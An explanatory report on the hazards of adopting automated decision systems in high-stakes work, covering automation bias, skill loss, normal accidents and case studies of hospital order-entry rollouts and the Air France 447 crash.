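# Risks during the adoption of automated decision systems in high-stakes work

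## What can go wrong while a decision tool is being adopted

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or recommends one to the person responsible for deciding. Examples include autopilots, share-trading programs, scores for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and calculations that turn income records into welfare debts. These systems leave different amounts of the work to people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a widely used ten-level scale from earlier engineering research, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Most of the trouble with adoption arises in the middle of that scale, where a person still reviews the output or has to step in when the system fails.

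A domain is high-stakes when one wrong decision can kill or injure someone, or take away their liberty, their income or their children, and the mistake is corrected late or never. Medicine, aviation, air defence, financial markets, courts and welfare agencies all qualify.

The adoption period runs from first live use until procedures, training and oversight have settled around the tool. It deserves separate study because a tool that improves safety over twenty years can still reduce it in the first year. Automation has a good long-run record in several of these fields. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft have made air travel significantly safer overall, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, credit automation with better safety and reliability in settings from nuclear power plants to airliners. Some harms arise in the first weeks because staff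 work slowly on unfamiliar screens while the old routine is half dismantled. These harms tend to fade, but others grow with time. A reviewer who checked every output in January, for example, may check very few by December.

Managers can often reduce the harm from a transition without giving up the tool. They can use a staged rollout, introducing the tool in steps and checking the results before each extension. They can also preserve fallback capacity, which is the people, skills and procedures needed to carry on the work when the tool is wrong or down. Engineers learned a lot about this in commercial aviation between 1970 and 2000. *Lessons Lost*, a series of reviews from the American research organisation MITRE, reports that the field is now forgetting what they learned as the people who did the work retire.

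### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over contrary evidence, or relying on the machine to detect problems. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a pharmacist dispenses ten times the right dose because the software printed it, even though the patient's chart rules it out. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor misses a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

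Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a machine less because it has worked well so far, as when a nurse with six patients stops looking at an infusion pump that has run without fault for months. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they do in most hospital wards and control rooms.

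They also found that experts as well as novices show complacency and automation bias. Practice alone does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. So a manager cannot assume that a senior or second reviewer provides an independent check. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) agree that the bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors, but they are more hopeful and argue that organisations can mitigate it through training, design and procedures. The two positions are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, but the earlier review should worry anyone whose safety case rests on training alone.

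People also reject good advice, so an override, meaning a person's decision to depart from the machine's output, can be wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions an automated plant she knew of where managers had to be present through the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also describes a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator made every decision anyway and checking the computer added to the work. Another study she cites found that people left decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. This seems to conflict with the finding that a heavy workload makes people complacent. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflict, but it is still a reason to doubt any simple rule about when people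 will trust a machine.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that automation leaves people with the rare hard cases while removing the practice they need to handle them. Her five-page paper mainly covers chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck, and has shaped nearly all later writing on the subject.

The problem starts when a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable tries to remove the operator by automating every task that can be specified. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and there is no reason to expect these to form a sensible job. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

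Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. After a long spell of watching an automated plant, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. This is skill loss, the decline of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes it over. A present-day example would be a radiologist who has read scans with software for years and finds reading them unaided harder than it used to be. The handover, when the machine returns control to a person, usually comes because something is already wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average.

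Knowledge of a process fades with disuse, just as manual skill does. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. Someone who must take over from an automated system within seconds does not have time to do the same.

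An operator whose only job is to watch the system and call for help may miss problems. Research on vigilance going back to 1950 suggests that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift until it no longer can.

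An organisation installs a computer to make decisions because it decides faster than a person and uses more variables. For the same reason, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this supervision an impossible task, and human judgement is an odd test if the organisation automated because that judgement was inadequate.

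Finally, she argues that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She proposes that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators if that isn't possible. She also proposes training them in general strategies, since nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined. Written procedures will not cover everything either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point by treating the variability of human performance, which engineers usually try to suppress, as something their own solutions depend on.

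Bainbridge reports a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had previously run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. If that is right, early results make the tool look better than it is. The organisation may believe that adoption is complete, because procedures are settled and the figures are good, while the people who could take over from the tool are retiring.

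The paper is an argument supported by small studies, and it does not estimate how often any of this causes harm. Some of it is about fast physical processes, whereas a caseworker reviewing a file operates no machinery and often has days to think. But its points about practice and about checking a system installed for its better judgement do not depend on speed, so they seem to apply to courts and benefits offices too.

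### Accidents nobody could stop, and people who take the blame

The sociologist Charles Perrow looked beyond Bainbridge's single operator and process to the structure of the whole system, prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In Elish's account, maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but then a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. The valves that should have let in backup water had been left closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

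*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and the result cascades through the system. Two properties make this possible. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that parts affect each other so fast that an error spreads before anyone can intervene, as when one faulty trading program drives down a price and dozens of others sell in response within a second. Perrow's remedy was to build in separate modules, so that a failure in one stays there. Where that was impossible and the potential harm was catastrophic, he thought society should do without the system.

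Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two properties but reject the fatalism. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. This seems the better view for anyone planning a rollout, because coupling is then partly a choice. An agency can limit a program to fifty notices a night instead of letting it send ten thousand.

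A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no person or body can fairly or practically be held to account. For example, a family might wrongly lose a benefit even though the vendor, the programmers, the agency and the caseworker each did only what their contract or manual required. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, listed four sources of such gaps in computing: many people contribute to the product, people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and firms own software without accepting liability for it.

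After an accident, a human operator often takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone. For example, a hospital might discipline a nurse for an overdose that a confusing screen made likely. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. After the accident at Three Mile Island, early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor if not for human failures. The commission also documented systemic problems and recommended more attention to control room design.

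Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. Her argument is about press coverage and public perception, mainly in the United States, and she does not claim to show how courts assign liability. We also cannot judge how common crumple zones are from a handful of famous accidents.

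### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how these effects combine.

Suppose people working alone make the wrong decision in 5% of cases. An organisation brings in a tool that is wrong in 3%, with a person reviewing each output. At first the reviewers are wary and catch 60% of the tool's errors, so 1.2% of decisions are still wrong. A year later they trust the tool and catch 20% of its errors, so 2.4% are wrong. Suppose also that the tool is wrong in 20% of cases under unusual conditions, such as a new disease or a change in the law. Horowitz and colleagues give some support for this assumption, noting that rule-based systems often improve performance in predictable settings and often do poorly in novel ones.

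| | Tool alone | With wary reviewers | With trusting reviewers | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 3% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Unusual conditions | 20% | 8% | 16% | 5% |

If *u* is the share of decisions that fall in unusual conditions, the overall error rate with trusting reviewers is 2.4(1 − *u*) + 16*u* per cent. This exceeds 5% only if *u* is greater than 2.6/13.6, or about 19%. With wary reviewers the threshold is about 56%. On these numbers, the tool is worth using in most circumstances, even with complacent reviewers.

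Anyone who watches only the overall error rate will miss a rise in errors among unusual cases. If 10% of decisions are unusual, trusting reviewers let through errors in 3.8% of all decisions. That is still better than people working alone, but it is twice the rate wary reviewers would let through. Over two fifths of the errors now fall in the unusual cases, where the error rate has risen from 5% to 16%.

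The 19% threshold is also sensitive to its assumptions. One is that people working without the tool do as well in unusual conditions as in ordinary ones, which probably overstates their performance. If they err in 10% of unusual cases, the threshold rises to about 30%. If reviewers lose so much skill that they catch no errors in unusual conditions, it falls to about 15%. Wrong overrides, which the table leaves out, change the threshold most. If reviewers overturn even 2% of the tool's correct outputs, it drops to about 5%.

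### What would count as evidence

A transition effect is a change in harm that the switch itself causes. To detect one, a researcher needs error or injury rates from before and after the switch, and rates for the same months from similar places that did not switch. The estimate is the change among the adopters minus the change in the comparison group. In an invented example, errors fall from 5% to 4.6% in hospitals that install a system, and from 5% to 4% in hospitals that do not. A simple before-and-after comparison shows an improvement of 0.4 percentage points. But something else was making all the hospitals safer, and subtracting the comparison group's 1-point improvement shows that the switch increased errors by an estimated 0.6 points.

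This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, and adopters are rarely a random sample. They may be richer, or already in trouble. A staged rollout helps because the sites that do not yet have the tool can serve as a comparison group. Researchers also need measurements at many dates. In the calculation above, a study in the first month finds 1.2% and a study a year later finds 2.4%, and either result alone would mislead. A new system often records errors that the paper files never did, so it is safest to count outcomes that do not depend on who reports them, such as deaths, as some studies of hospital software do. Skill loss needs a separate test in which people work with the tool switched off.

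Accident reports alone are not enough to judge a decision tool's safety, because they leave out the total number of decisions and the failures that the tool or its reviewers prevented. For this reason, Dulac and colleagues insist that safety comparisons use accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Bainbridge had noticed a related problem with data on designers' errors. People report some kinds of error more readily than others and disagree about where an error came from.

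Even expert judgements about cause can change. Months after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) presented it as the sort of cascade that normal accidents produce. By December 2012, the plant's owner had admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow wrote that the disaster resulted from management failures and was not a normal accident.

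A careful investigation can still establish how a failure happened, such as which valve was shut, what the screen displayed, and who had the authority to stop. Disasters that occur once in a decade may never be numerous enough for a statistical comparison, in which case the investigator's account is the best evidence available. That account can justify fixing the screen, but it doesn't establish whether the old way of working would have killed fewer people.

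## Hospital order entry: deaths before and after the switch

With computerized order entry, doctors select drugs, tests and treatments on a screen instead of writing their orders on paper, and the software sends each order to the pharmacy, laboratory or clinic that carries it out. The software may also warn of an allergy or a dangerous dose, and it offers order sets, which are ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition. The software doesn't diagnose, and the doctor still makes nearly every decision, so it belongs near the low end of the ten-level scale of automation.

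*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) describes how an intensive care unit in Riyadh used to handle paper orders. Doctors wrote the orders, nurses faxed them to a pharmacy, and a pharmacist checked them and copied them out. Somebody could misread or miscopy an order at each step.

American hospitals bought order entry largely to prevent such errors. A 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, encouraged them to do so, as did the Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for hospital safety. A federal law later subsidised the purchases. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found that patients suffered about half as many preventable drug injuries under order entry as under paper (a risk ratio of 0.47). But it excluded studies of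 children, and most of the studies it pooled only compared hospitals before and after the switch.

### Pittsburgh

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced order entry hospital-wide over six days in 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues expected fewer deaths afterwards among children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care (*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, 2005). In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died, roughly 21 fewer.

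The two groups of children might have differed in how ill they were, so Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors related to death. Before adjustment, the odds of death (the number who died divided by the number who survived) were about 2.4 times as high after the switch as before it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 3.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.94 to 5.55. The recorded differences between the groups therefore do not explain the rise, since adjusting for them made it larger.

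The most likely explanation is delay. Doctors used to write orders for critically ill children who were still on their way from another hospital. The new software accepted orders only after the child had arrived, according to Christopher Longhurst, a physician who later led a similar project at Stanford and discussed the case in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013).

Entering the orders also took longer. Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, told Relias Media's *Study* that an order written by hand in seconds could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care, because the vendor had designed the system for general wards. The doctor could not add an order while a pharmacist was working on another, even if the child was getting worse. The medical news site MDedge reported that the hospital also lacked working order sets and that a nurse had to activate each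 order before the pharmacy processed it.

Before the switch, nurses could take urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bed. Afterward, the drugs came from the hospital pharmacy, according to Carr and First's (2014) summary of the study, *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at computers and less at the bedside, where they might have seen a child deteriorate. These explanations are plausible, but we cannot determine from the death rates how much each contributed.

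The study has serious weaknesses. It covers one hospital and has no comparison group. Five months cannot cover every season, and the mix of childhood illness changes over the year. The hospital also centralised its pharmacy services during the switch, so the study measured the combined effect of these changes rather than of the software alone. That distinction matters a great deal to another hospital deciding whether to buy the same software.

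It is also unclear how long the harm lasted. Longhurst said the whole increase came from the first three months, and Healthcare Innovation reports that the Pittsburgh staff later found the causes and reversed the effects. That would fit a temporary adoption problem, but the account is second-hand, and Han and colleagues followed the children for only five months.

### Hospitals that learned from Pittsburgh

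Before Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system a year later, its leaders worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes the precautions they took. The hospital prepared standard order sets to make entry faster, kept a way of getting drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Deaths in its children's intensive care unit did not rise in the 13 months after the switch.

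In Riyadh, a team spent a year converting the paper order sets and training staff. The hospital used a different vendor's system and introduced it first in adult intensive care. Specialists gave support around the clock for the first two weeks. When staff found certain intravenous orders too slow, the team reduced them from more than three steps to one. Al-Dorzi and colleagues found no significant change in deaths after one month, three months or a year.

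Longhurst's hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, began planning its own switch a month after the Pittsburgh study appeared. Its managers included the death rate among 32 measures they reported to the board, and also tracked the time from an urgent order to its result. *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate* (2010), by Longhurst and eight co-authors, reports that deaths, after adjustment, fell by 20% in the 18 months following the switch in November 2007.

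| Hospital | Patients | Period before and after | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred in | 13 months, 5 months | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 13 months, 13 months | 4.2% | 3.46% |
| Riyadh | Intensive care patients aged 12 and over | 24 months, 12 months | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Stanford | All patients except obstetric ones | Nearly 7 years, 18 months | 1.01 per 100 discharges | 0.72 per 100 discharges |

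None of these studies had a comparison hospital, so the good results call for as much caution as the bad one. Stanford's baseline went back to 2001, and children's medicine may have improved over those years for reasons unrelated to the software. The confidence interval for the fall in deaths runs from 0.8% to 40%, and Stanford Medicine (2010) acknowledged that other patient care initiatives may have contributed. Longhurst's team found no significant change in harm from medication, although reducing that harm was the main reason for buying such systems. They suspect that faster results and easier access to patients' records helped instead.

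The Riyadh study was also too small to rule out an early rise. Only 75 patients entered the unit in the first month, and the confidence interval for that month's odds ratio reaches 3.2, almost as high as the Pittsburgh estimate. The Seattle study covered 13 months, so its overall result could miss a rise in deaths during the first few weeks. Still, the Seattle hospital used the same software as Pittsburgh for similarly vulnerable children and had no overall increase in deaths, which is good evidence that the software alone did not make the harm inevitable.

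### Seventeen hospitals with a comparison group

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016), in *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record*, had a better design. They measured how patient outcomes changed at 17 American hospitals that switched to new record systems, which hold patients' notes and results and usually include order entry. They then subtracted the changes at 399 other hospitals in the same regions. The data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the study compared the 90 days before each switch with the 90 days after.

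Raw 30-day mortality at the 17 hospitals rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Comparison with other hospitals showed no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents, though a manager looking only at the 17 might have suspected harm. Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears* reports the same result for sicker patients and for hospitals moving from paper.

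Barnett and colleagues included only hospitals that switched in a single day. That makes their result more reassuring, since a sudden switch gives staff little time to adapt. But the switch could have gone badly at one of the 17 hospitals without showing in the average, and the study provides no evidence about children. The lack of a statistically significant result also does not rule out a small increase in deaths.

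Other studies suggest a modest benefit over the longer run. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies and estimated that the odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records. Only two of the 54 studies it reviewed reported higher mortality, and one of those was Han's. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) also found slightly lower 30-day mortality after adoption at 708 hospitals. It compared the two years before the adoption year with the two years after it, so it left out the adoption year itself, when a transition would do most harm.

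### Why the 0.11 figure is not a rise at adoption

Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, counted the electronic functions each American hospital had, such as order entry or electronic test results, and related the count to 30-day mortality from 2008 to 2013. At the start, each function was associated with mortality 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, mortality fell by 0.09 points per function per year. For each new function that hospitals added during the study, mortality fell by 0.21 points a year.

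For a hospital that started with *b* functions and added none, these estimates imply a difference in mortality after *t* years of

0.11*b* − 0.09*bt* percentage points,

compared with a hospital that had no functions. With five functions, the difference starts at 0.55 points and reaches zero after 0.11/0.09, or about 1.2 years. It is tempting to conclude that a new system increases deaths for about 15 months and then starts to save lives.

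The 0.11 figure cannot measure a rise in mortality at adoption, because it compares different hospitals at the start of the data rather than the same hospitals before and after adoption. Some of these hospitals had installed their functions years earlier. Suppose a large hospital has ten functions and a small one has two, and the large one's mortality is 0.88 points higher because it treats sicker patients. That gap works out to 0.11 points per function even if the computers harmed no one.

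The estimate for newly added functions comes closer to measuring the effect of switching, and it points to a fall in deaths. But a yearly trend can hide a rise in deaths in the first three months, and hospitals that add software may also be improving in other ways. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most. The study supports waiting before judging the benefits, but it does not measure deaths caused by switching.

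### The Veterans Affairs rollout

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. In 2018 it signed a contract with the software company Cerner, which Oracle later bought, to replace its record system. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new system on 24 October 2020.

In Spokane the software lost orders without notifying the doctors who had placed them. To order a follow-up visit, for example, a doctor had to choose a clinic from a drop-down list. The list included clinics that nobody had linked to that type of order, and the software could not deliver the order to them. If the doctor chose one of those clinics, the software accepted the signed order, displayed it as successful, and put it in a store called the unknown queue, which staff could not see. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (VA Office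 of Inspector General, 2022) reports that by June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, about three quarters of them for radiology.

This led to errors of omission, because the old system had rejected invalid orders and alerted the doctor, so staff had good reason to assume that a signed order had gone through. A radiology technician reported the first lost orders four days after the switch, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. In one case a doctor ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, and the order went into the queue. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and had to go into hospital. The department's own reviewers found 149 cases of harm from the queue and classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor.

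Cerner's customers had discussed the queue on a company help forum since 2014, but the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner gave the department usable information about it before the switch. Cerner later said that a VA leader had approved the queue, but that leader denied knowing about it. The department's deputy secretary blamed most unfulfilled orders on human error, such as data entry mistakes. This explanation would have made the doctors a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, but the inspectors rejected it because the software had offered the invalid choices and accepted them.

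Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. In June 2022 the head of the programme told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had checked it that morning and found 522.

The department was introducing the system one group of hospitals at a time, but a staged rollout offers little protection if bad results at one stage do not stop the next. David Case (2024), the deputy inspector general, testified that the department's leaders knew in 2021 that users were still having difficulties but extended the system to four more medical centres anyway. Inspectors found some of the known safety problems again in Columbus, Ohio, more than a year later.

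Running two systems side by side created another danger. In The Spokesman-Review's *House panel questions VA plan to launch long-stalled computer system in Illinois*, Case described a veteran who went five days without a critical medication because staff had entered the prescription in the new system, where users of the old one couldn't see it. He said faulty sharing of prescription data could threaten the safety of 250,000 veterans.

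The department halted new launches in April 2023, except at one hospital near Chicago that it shares with the military. By August 2025, its internal data had linked the system to more than 4,600 cases of harm, including six deaths, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Leaders of VA health record program tell lawmakers system is on track* (2025). These figures come without a comparable count for the old system, so they cannot show whether patients were safer before the switch.

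Launches resumed at four Michigan sites on 11 April 2026. According to Federal News Network's *VA EHR reboot aims for faster deployments after years of delays* (2026), the department now switches hospitals region by region so that neighbouring hospitals use the same records, and Oracle sends people to help staff as they work. The department blamed many earlier problems on local modifications, so it now installs one standard version. ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage* (2026) reports that 13 hospitals switched in 2026, the last two on 24 October. That brought the total to 19, and 26 more are planned for 2027.

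The early signs are better than they were in 2020. Paul Lawrence, the current deputy secretary, says in MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026) that there have been no critical patient safety issues since the restart and that staff watch the order queues more closely. MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the Michigan hospitals generally meeting their targets, but the auditors relied on the department's own assessments. Most of the roughly 600 findings from the department's Michigan review concerned education and training.

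An Oracle executive told Congress in November that the company had not traced any safety incident since the restart to the system, but that open reviews might still find one. She estimated that 1,000 to 1,800 patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old, according to FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors*. It is too soon to call the restart safe. One Spokane patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment after the software lost the order, and such harm would not yet have appeared at hospitals that switched in October.

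### What separates the harmful switch from the harmless ones

The choice of product explains little of the difference in deaths, since Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same one. Speed alone doesn't explain it either, because Pittsburgh switched in six days, while the hospitals Barnett studied each switched in one and showed no overall harm. Local modification explains just as little, since Longhurst's team changed the standard software heavily and deaths at their hospital fell.

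In Pittsburgh, the new routine delayed treatment for children who could not wait, and staff had lost the quicker ways of getting drugs. Carcillo thought doctors should have had another way to get drugs in emergencies, but he expected the hospital to object that this would defeat the purpose of the system. The Seattle hospital kept such an option. In Spokane, the delays were longer and most patients' needs were less urgent, but staff could not work around a failure they didn't know about.

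The hospitals where the switch did no harm also tended to look for problems early. Stanford's managers tracked deaths and waiting times from the start, and the Riyadh team rewrote slow orders as staff reported them. Nobody has tested these precautions one at a time, and hospitals that prepare carefully may be better run in general, so we cannot say which precaution matters most. But they cost little compared with the software. Before going live, a hospital can time an urgent drug order from the doctor's decision to the drug's arrival at the bedside, and send a few deliberately misdirected orders to check that somebody gets a warning.

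## The automated airline cockpit: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Automation does far more of the work in an airliner than order-entry software does in a hospital. For most of a flight, the autopilot steers and the autothrust sets the engine power, while two pilots watch, plan and talk to controllers. Many newer jets are also fly-by-wire, meaning that moving the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which works out how far to move the control surfaces. Designers used this arrangement to add flight envelope protection, in which the computer restricts manoeuvres that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, such as raising the nose too far for its speed.

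### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Airbus sorts airliners into four generations in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026). The third dates from 1980 and has electronic displays and flight-management computers. The fourth began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Over the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for third-generation jets.

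Loss of control in flight caused about a third of fatal accidents over the last 20 years, more than any other cause, and it is the kind of accident that envelope protection addresses most directly. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, with data to the end of 2023, reports a rate of these accidents 90% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for the third generation. With two more years of data, the rate is 91% lower, and the fourth generation had no fatal accident of this kind in the last decade.

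Airbus has an interest in this result. Its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so the comparison is largely between Airbus jets and other makers' older designs. Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, although the aircraft entered service in 2017. Its definition of loss of control excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so a crash in which faulty automation pushed the nose down might not count. Airbus also omits the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Training and regulation also improved over the same decades. These points seem unlikely to account for all of a tenfold difference, but they make its exact size doubtful.

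The curves show very little about adoption, because each starts in a generation's tenth year of service and each point is a ten-year average. The fourth generation's first point is therefore 1997, and a bad start in 1988 would not be visible in that average.

Three A320s had fatal crashes in the type's first four years, which gives some reason to suspect that the aircraft was riskier while pilots were still new to its cockpit. Three crashes are too few to establish this, and other aircraft also crashed in those years. In the last of the three, near Strasbourg in January 1992, French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Mistaking one mode for another is the sort of error to expect from pilots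 new to a cockpit.

### Air France 447, minute by minute

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight using its recorders, which search teams recovered two years later from a depth of 3,900 metres. The account below follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), with times in UTC.

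At about 2:02 the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on the aircraft type, while the other was 37 and had 4,479. The captain had implied that the younger man was his relief but never formally said so, and in the emergency the older man soon took the lead.

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a degraded mode without the usual protection against a stall.

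An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. At handover the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. Even in alternate law it would roughly hold its altitude by itself, and the pilot only had to keep the wings level with moderate movements of the stick.

Instead he moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice.

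At 2:10:16, the other copilot said, "We've lost the speeds." He read out messages from the central display in no clear order, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display recovered after being wrong for only 29 seconds.

At 2:10:51, the stall warning started again and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set full power and pulled the nose up. For the first few seconds, pushing the nose down would still have brought the aircraft back within its limits. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and began to fall.

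The captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he had left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speed was so low that the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. The crew therefore heard the alarm when they took the correct action, after it had been silent while the stall was deepest. The captain did not recognise the stall either.

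**2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the Atlantic, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody survived.

### Why nobody recognised the stall

The automation shut down because the computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the display showed the pilots only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust and the change to alternate law. New messages also quickly replaced old ones. Air France taught crews to diagnose a fault by reading that display. Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months earlier, but in that exercise the faulty readings produced no messages, so the real failure looked quite different.

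The Air France 447 pilots never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had never applied the procedure's emergency manoeuvre either, and that pilots in earlier incidents had often dismissed a stall warning as false. These findings make it hard to attribute the accident to two unusually poor pilots.

The cockpit was also very loud. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The investigators think the crew may not have taken in the stall warning at all.

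Another possible influence was the flight director, a pair of green bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back automatically with a new target, a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. At times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. If the pilot flying followed them, as the investigators think likely, he made an error of commission. The unreliable-airspeed procedure includes switching the bars off for this reason.

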